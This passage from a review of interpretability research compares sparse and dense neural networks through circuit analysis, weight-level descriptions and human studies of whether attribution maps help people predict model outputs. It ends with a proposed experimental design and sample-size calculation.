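Each new unit reads a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. Yan and colleagues replaced the matrices in all 12 blocks of GPT-2 Small, an older language model, and adjusted the remaining nonzero values. The decomposed model had a loss of 3.44, about the same as a model they had trained with sparse weights from the start (3.45), and used less than 1% as much text as that model. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits had broadly similar numbers of edges. On the other two, the decomposed model's circuits passed the necessity test, but ablating the sparsely trained model's circuits hardly reduced its performance or even improved it.

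Small circuits may therefore not require sparse training, as long as the method can choose new units. However, only about 68% of the weights in the sparsely trained model were zero, a far smaller share than in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, so this comparison does not test their best case.

Yan and colleagues also split one matrix into dense factors, which reproduced the original exactly but needed more edges for the same sufficiency and necessity. They attribute the difference to sparse connections rather than to the splitting itself. But counting edges favours this conclusion from the start. In that layer of GPT-2 Small, every unit of a dense factorisation has 3,840 connections, so even a circuit with the same number of units would have more edges. The comparison also leaves out the model's own neurons, the natural baseline for testing whether decomposition makes a dense model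 simpler.

A practical reason to prefer such methods is the amount of computation involved. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "quotation mark type" channel and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. This suggests that a sparse model might help explain a dense one, but they tried it on only two tasks.

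### Describing when a single weight matters

Circuit analysis starts with a task the researcher has chosen, but one weight may take part in many tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead start with a weight, set it to zero, and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads the surrounding text and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as small computer programs, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from". The highest-scoring candidate becomes the weight's description.

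To score a description, they measure the model's loss under four conditions:

- L_0: the weight is intact everywhere.
- L_off: the weight is zero everywhere.
- L_in: the weight is active only where the description holds.
- L_out: the weight is active only where the description does not hold.

The scores are

recovery = 1 − (L_in − L_0) / (L_off − L_0)

inverse = 1 − (L_out − L_0) / (L_off − L_0)

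score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose the four losses are 2.000, 2.010, 2.002 and 2.009. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. With the weight active only where the description holds, the loss is 0.002 above normal, so recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. With the weight active only elsewhere, the loss is 0.009 above normal, so the inverse is 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75.

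A description that is true of every token would score perfectly without explaining anything, so the method rejects any description that holds for more than half of the tokens. The strictest result, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its average score on ten new samples of text is high enough and clearly above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust rate |
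|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights, so the zeros in the sparse models don't raise their scores. Testing on new text matters most for the dense models. Almost none of the descriptions behind Pythia's 12.0% still work on new text.

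The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, since those two models share a design and training text. They may still differ in how well they predict text, because one has far fewer weights. Sparse models also have more weights with a large individual effect, which are easier to describe reliably. In a dense model, one weight's effect can be so small that noise hides it. This explains only part of the gap, because the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

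Describing a unit's input weights can reveal distinctions that are not visible in its activation. For example, one unit in the model from Gao and colleagues is active on numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In a dense network, the same unit might have thousands of inputs, few of which anyone could describe.

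Most weights have no such description even in the sparse models, though the method may miss some. Its programs usually use only two or three neighbouring tokens, so they cannot express ideas such as "inside a quotation" or "about a person". Changing the language model that writes the descriptions moved the rates by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Even a perfect description shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the answer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also did not test whether people who read the descriptions could predict the model's behaviour.

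## Testing whether people understand the sparse model better

A sparse network can have small circuits and easily described weights without being any easier for people to understand. To test whether it is easier, researchers have to give people explanations of a sparse model and a dense one, and compare what people can do with each. A few studies have done something close to this, with mixed results.

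### Liking an explanation and being able to use it

In the simplest kind of study, participants see two attribution maps and choose the one that looks more reasonable. Their choices measure plausibility but provide little evidence of whether they have learned how the model works.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies in which 950 people used explanations of image classifiers. On a scale where 3 is fair and 4 is good, participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.7 on average after reading about it and 3.8 after using it. The average fell to 3.5 after they learned how many questions they had answered correctly. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

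The same participants valued explanations enough that, on average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

A performance test instead asks questions that have right answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, defines the utility of an explanation as

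utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predict a model's output correctly 74% of the time with a map and 66% of the time without one, the utility is the difference, 0.08. The 74% means little by itself, because people can guess many of a good classifier's answers from the photograph alone.

### Four tasks and what they measure

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict the model's output, but the explanation may reveal the answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine a map that only encodes the model's prediction. Participants who saw it could predict perfectly without learning anything about how the model classifies. Colin and colleagues therefore show explanations while participants are learning but not during the test.

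Another task is to predict the effect of a change to the input, such as covering part of a photograph. This comes closer to measuring whether people know what causes a unit's response, because someone who has noticed that a unit responds to photographs of dogs may still not know whether the response depends on the eyes, the fur or the grass in the background.

Researchers who study single units often show people examples and ask which of two new images will activate the unit more. A high score means people have some idea of what the unit responds to, but they may not know how the network uses the unit to reach a decision.

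Finally, researchers can test how useful an explanation is for debugging by training a model to rely on a misleading cue and seeing whether people discover the fault. As with the stickers and emoji in earlier tests, the researchers must first confirm that the model depends on the cue.

### Attractive explanations often failed to help

Between 2021 and 2023, several large studies tested explanations that researchers had previously judged mostly by appearance. One popular kind is the feature visualization, a synthetic picture that a program adjusts until it activates a unit as strongly as possible. These pictures can show recognisable eyes or fur, and some researchers believed they isolate what causes a unit to respond.

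Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what activates a unit. They recruited five groups of 50 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. The group with no reference pictures was right 60% of the time, and the group with feature visualizations 67%. The other three groups, which saw ordinary photographs that activate the unit or other kinds of pictures, scored between 66% and 67%. Feature visualizations therefore helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. Later studies also included a group without reference pictures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization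 for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), for example, randomly assigned 191 people to see one of three kinds of feature visualization or none.

Kim and colleagues found that explanations can make people trust wrong answers. In one study, 50 participants saw Grad-CAM heatmaps from a bird species classifier and judged whether each prediction was right. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. In a harder task, participants saw unlabeled heatmaps for four species and had to pick the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A study that tested only correct predictions would have overstated how useful the heatmaps were.

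*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which tend to be unreliable, and that it hides some of the values that certain models use to decide. These are fair criticisms of how *HIVE* treats models that compare an image with stored examples, but they hardly affect the choice between four heatmaps, which involves no ratings.

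Colin and colleagues ran the most careful of these experiments, with 1,150 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each participant went through three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. The training images came with the model's answer and, in most groups, an attribution map. About 30 people in each group passed the quality checks.

Participants worked on three problems. In the first, they had to discover that a classifier was wrongly using the background to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, they had to learn how a classifier distinguishes two families of leaves. In the third, a standard ImageNet classifier confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images were ones it had misclassified. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

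| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient image | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped a lot in exposing the faulty background cue. Plain gradient images had no statistically clear effect there, but they were among the best explanations for leaves. None of the six attribution methods in the study helped with the foxes.

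The unrelated map was a placebo. It marked regions that tend to attract human attention and did not depend on the classifier. If it had raised scores, the benefit of the real maps might have come from participants paying closer attention.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A map can mark the ears of both species without showing which property of the ears matters. In support, they found that attribution methods were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike.

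Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help participants, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a heatmap located the object and how confident participants were in the prediction. A sparse model whose maps score better on these measures may therefore be no easier for people to predict.

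### Sparse activity and compact pictures

Two large data sets allow a more direct look at sparsity. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* asked more than 1,900 people which of two images would activate a unit more, for 767 units in nine vision models. With ordinary photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, but the two images they compared were the most extreme in the whole collection. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers chose slightly less extreme images, so participants had recognised the images that activated the unit most strongly without understanding its behaviour in general.

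The same study tested whether rarely active units are easier to understand, since they might respond to something very specific, and found no meaningful relation. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports some support for a related idea, that interpretable features respond to a more concentrated part of the range of possible images. It used an automatic measure of interpretability that had been checked against human answers. The two results concern different kinds of sparsity, and neither study compared a sparse network with a dense one.

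More recently, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how well people understood features from six large vision models and how much the heatmaps of those features could be compressed. A heatmap with a few bright pixels in one place compresses more than one with scattered bright pixels. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to score better on all three measures of interpretability, but the correlation was statistically significant for only one of them (p = 0.021). Correcting for the three comparisons would raise that p-value to about 0.06. With only six models, this is weak evidence that models with more compact heatmaps are easier for people to understand, and other differences between the models could explain the correlation.

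### Sparse final layers made a model easier to predict

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* provides the clearest evidence from human studies in favour of sparsity. Its dense and sparse models share every layer except the last. For each ImageNet class, the dense final layer combines 2,048 features from the layer below, while the sparse one uses only about 20 to 30.

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw pictures illustrating five of the features that a layer used for one class, and each feature's weight, but not the name of the class. They predicted which of three photographs the model would match most strongly with that class. Over 1,000 tasks, they were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The result was similar whether or not the right photograph actually showed the class, so participants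 were not simply recognising the object.

The comparison was well controlled, since the dense and sparse versions of a standard ImageNet classifier used the same features and had similar accuracy. But a person can learn much more from five features about a sparse layer than about a dense one. Keeping only the ten features with the largest weights for each class reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 58.5% for the dense layer and from 72.2% to 69.8% for the sparse one. Participants in the dense condition may have fully understood the five features and still lacked most of the information they needed.

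The study shows that a short list of features describes a sparse layer better than it describes a dense one. This helps because nobody will read a list of 2,048 features. But the study doesn't show that people understood the features themselves any better.

The researchers also used sparse final layers to look for faults in language models that detect toxic comments. One model had been trained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. Its sparse layer showed that it now treated them as signs that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, which was enough to change the verdict. The comment was already borderline, but the example shows how a researcher can use a short list of features to identify a possible fault, then confirm it by changing the input.

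### Pruning for one image made pictures of neurons more useful

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also ran a human study of their method SPADE, which prunes a copy of a dense network for a single image. They used 100 photographs that a 50-layer ResNet had misclassified. In each, they marked one region that counted toward the correct class and another that counted toward the class the network had chosen. Participants then saw a feature visualization of the output unit for one of the two classes, without the class name, and picked which of the two regions they thought activated the unit.

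The 24 volunteers gave 746 answers. They picked the right region 69.8% of the time when the picture came from the pruned copy, and 56.7% when it came from the original network. Much of the gain came from a drop in "undecided" responses, from 22.9% to 12.6%. When volunteers did choose a region, their success rate rose from 73.6% to 79.9%.

The region counted as correct was the one marked by Score-CAM, another attribution method, applied to the dense network. Participants succeeded when their choice agreed with this second explanation, which could itself be wrong. A firmer test would cover each region in turn and count as correct the one that lowers the class score more when covered. Like SPADE's trigger tests, the study concerns explanations of a dense network.

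### People preferred pruned models slightly but did worse with their maps

In *Less is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) come closest to testing whether people understand pruned classifiers better than dense ones. They pruned a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNette, keeping a half, a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the weights in its convolutional layers. Workers on Mechanical Turk then gave 37,500 answers about Grad-CAM maps from the dense and pruned networks.

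Most of these answers were preferences. In a first round, participants who had a preference chose the half-pruned network over the dense one 53.4% of the time, but chose the most heavily pruned network only 47.1% of the time. In a second round, they rated pairs of maps on a scale from −2 to +2, where zero meant both were equally reasonable. The network with an eighth of its weights did best overall, with an average advantage of 0.027 over the dense network.

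That difference is tiny on a scale four points wide. Ratings of the same pair typically varied by about one point between people, so even with 2,500 independent ratings the average would have a standard error of about 0.02. Agreement between raters was also very low, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.086, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These ratings do not establish that people prefer the maps of pruned networks.

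The other experiment measured performance. Participants saw only the 10% of an image that the map ranked highest and had to pick the object from a list of ten.

| Share of weights kept | Correct answers | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| All (dense) | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| One half | 86.4% | 9.0% |
| One quarter | 82.1% | 12.6% |
| One eighth | 81.2% | 13.4% |
| One thirty-second | 81.3% | 14.2% |

Each row rests on 2,500 answers. The gain of 0.6 points at half the weights could easily be chance, but the drop of about four points under heavier pruning is too large for that. So the network with the best preference ratings had the worst result when people had to use its maps. Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning is a "sweet spot", but the performance data are equally consistent with mild pruning making no difference.

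A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because participants named the object rather than the model's prediction. If a pruned network recognises parachutes partly by the sky, a correct map will mark the sky, and people who see only that part will fail to name the parachute. Their accuracy for parachutes did fall from 88.0% to 71.2% when a quarter of the weights remained, while for dogs it rose from 90.0% to 95.6%. The task measures how recognisable the marked region is, which is closer to measuring the map's plausibility than people's understanding of the network.

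### Programs that stand in for people

Human studies are slow and expensive. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. This is one reason researchers developed the Machine Interpretability Score, a program that von Rad and Seuffert used instead of participants in their study of pruning.

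For each of the two images to choose between, the program computes

d = (similarity to strongly activating examples) − (similarity to weakly activating examples)

Suppose d is 0.4 for the image that activates the unit more and −0.1 for the other. The difference is 0.5, so the program favours the correct image. A formula converts this difference into a probability, and the score is the average probability over 20 such choices.

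Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with existing human answers. The correlation was 0.98 for the averages of whole models and 0.80 for single units. Human scores for single units are noisy, so even a perfect predictor could have reached only about 0.82. They then used the program to select the easiest and hardest units in two networks, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the results from 236 new participants.

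The agreement is strong, but these comparisons used only dense networks. Nobody has shown that the score agrees with people's judgments on pruned networks. This is worth checking because von Rad and Seuffert found high scores even in damaged networks that classified no better than chance.

Zimmermann and colleagues also applied the score to 835 vision models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. If the same holds among models of the same design, pruning could raise the score just by lowering accuracy, which is another reason to compare equally accurate models.

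Studies of language model features usually use another language model in place of human judges. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the texts that most activate a feature, describes what they have in common and grades how clear the pattern is. The study grades 100 features for each method and checks the grades against human annotators. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly compares machine-written and human-written descriptions of features in vision models.

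Such grades can be misleading even when they match human opinion. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) finds shortcuts in the evaluation data that can inflate explanations' scores. It also cites a study whose title states that automated interpretability metrics "do not distinguish trained and random transformers". Researchers who use these scores to compare sparse and dense models should therefore also score a scrambled copy of each model, as in a randomization check.

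### Designing a study of sparse and dense models

No human study so far has compared how well people can predict the output of a whole sparse network with how well they can predict that of an equally accurate dense one. Such a study could borrow most of its design from Colin and colleagues.

The test would need six groups of people, three predicting the sparse model's outputs and three predicting the dense model's. For each model, one group sees the model's own attribution maps during training, one sees no maps, and one sees placebo maps from a scrambled copy of the same model. Each person belongs to only one group, because anyone who has practised on one model or seen the same images will do better the second time.

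The scrambled copy should keep the original pattern of connections, so that its maps have a similar texture to the real ones. If people learn just as much from the scrambled copy's maps, the benefit comes from the outlines in the photographs or from people paying closer attention.

Here are some invented results:

| Maps during training | Sparse model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 62% |
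| Placebo | 70% | 61% |
| The model's own | 80% | 70% |

People predict the sparse model ten points better than the dense one when they see each model's own maps, and eight points better when they see no maps. The sparse model's maps add ten points and the dense model's add eight, so cleaner maps account for at most two points of the gap. A researcher who tested people only with maps (the bottom row) would have attributed all ten points to the maps.

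The sparse and dense models should be equally accurate, and the dense model should have had the same extra training as the sparse one. Otherwise, participants can predict one model's answers better just by naming what they see. Someone who always gives the true class will correctly predict 95% of the answers from a 95% accurate model, but only 80% from an 80% accurate one, without knowing anything about either model.

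For the same reason, half of the test images should be ones the model gets wrong, so that a participant who always names the true class scores only 50%. Researchers should report results separately for the model's right and wrong predictions, since Kim and colleagues found a large difference between them. Images on which the two models disagree are especially useful, because participants who rely on general knowledge of the subject would give the same answer in both groups, and that answer can match only one model's prediction.

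Participants should also predict what the network will do when part of an image is covered. Each group should see several networks trained from different random seeds.

### How many people it takes

Suppose people predict the dense model correctly 70% of the time and the sparse model 80% of the time. The number of independent answers each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

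Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real (the study's power). The calculation is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 291 answers.

Answers from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task or try harder. If the correlation between a person's answers is ρ and each person gives m answers, the required number grows by a factor of

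1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs 291 × 1.9 ≈ 553 answers, or 56 people.

Asking each person more questions helps less and less. With 40 answers per person, the study still needs 36 people per group, and no number of questions reduces that below 30. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more people, about 238 per group to distinguish 75% from 70% with ten answers per person.

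Testing whether maps help more with the sparse model also takes more people, because it compares four success rates instead of two. Suppose people score 60% on both models without maps, and maps raise this to 70% for the dense model and 80% for the sparse one. Detecting that ten-point difference in benefit takes about 127 people in each of the four groups.

Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per group, each answering 21 questions. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each group's answers are worth about 210 independent ones, and a comparison of two such groups would miss a true rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% about a third of the time. So although most of the maps did no better than no explanation, their result for foxes does not rule out a modest benefit.

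A study also has to recruit extra people, because some answers will be unusable. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, about 43% of the answers failed the quality checks, which excluded people who rushed, missed obvious questions or took part more than once. Researchers should set these rules before collecting data, as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues did in 2021, so that they cannot choose whom to exclude after seeing the results.

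### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

People can predict a model well from a map that is wrong about how the model works. Suppose a classifier labels an animal a wolf if there is snow in the photograph and a husky if there isn't, and that 90% of the wolves stand on snow and 90% of the huskies on grass. Participants are shown a false map that highlights the animals' muzzles. They learn to tell wolves from huskies by the muzzle, so they predict the classifier's answer correctly 90% of the time. If people without a map were right 70% of the time, the false map would have a utility of 0.20.

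Including more of the model's errors in the test would expose the problem, because these participants would be wrong about every photograph of a wolf on grass or a husky on snow. Hiding the map during the test would not expose it, because they have already learned the wrong rule.

But errors can expose a false explanation only if it leads to different predictions from the true one. Suppose instead that the classifier uses the ears, the map highlights the muzzle, and every photograph clearly shows both. People who look at the muzzle will predict the classifier's output just as accurately as people who look at the ears, including on many of its mistakes. To find out which feature the classifier uses, a researcher has to cover the ears and the muzzle in turn and measure the change in the model's output.

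An explanation can also be faithful without helping people predict the model. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, since it determines every output, but nobody could use it to predict one. A sparse model with a thousandth of the weights has a much shorter list, which may still be far too long to read. A study can check for both problems on the same images by testing whether participants can predict the model's answers and whether covering the parts they relied on changes those answers.
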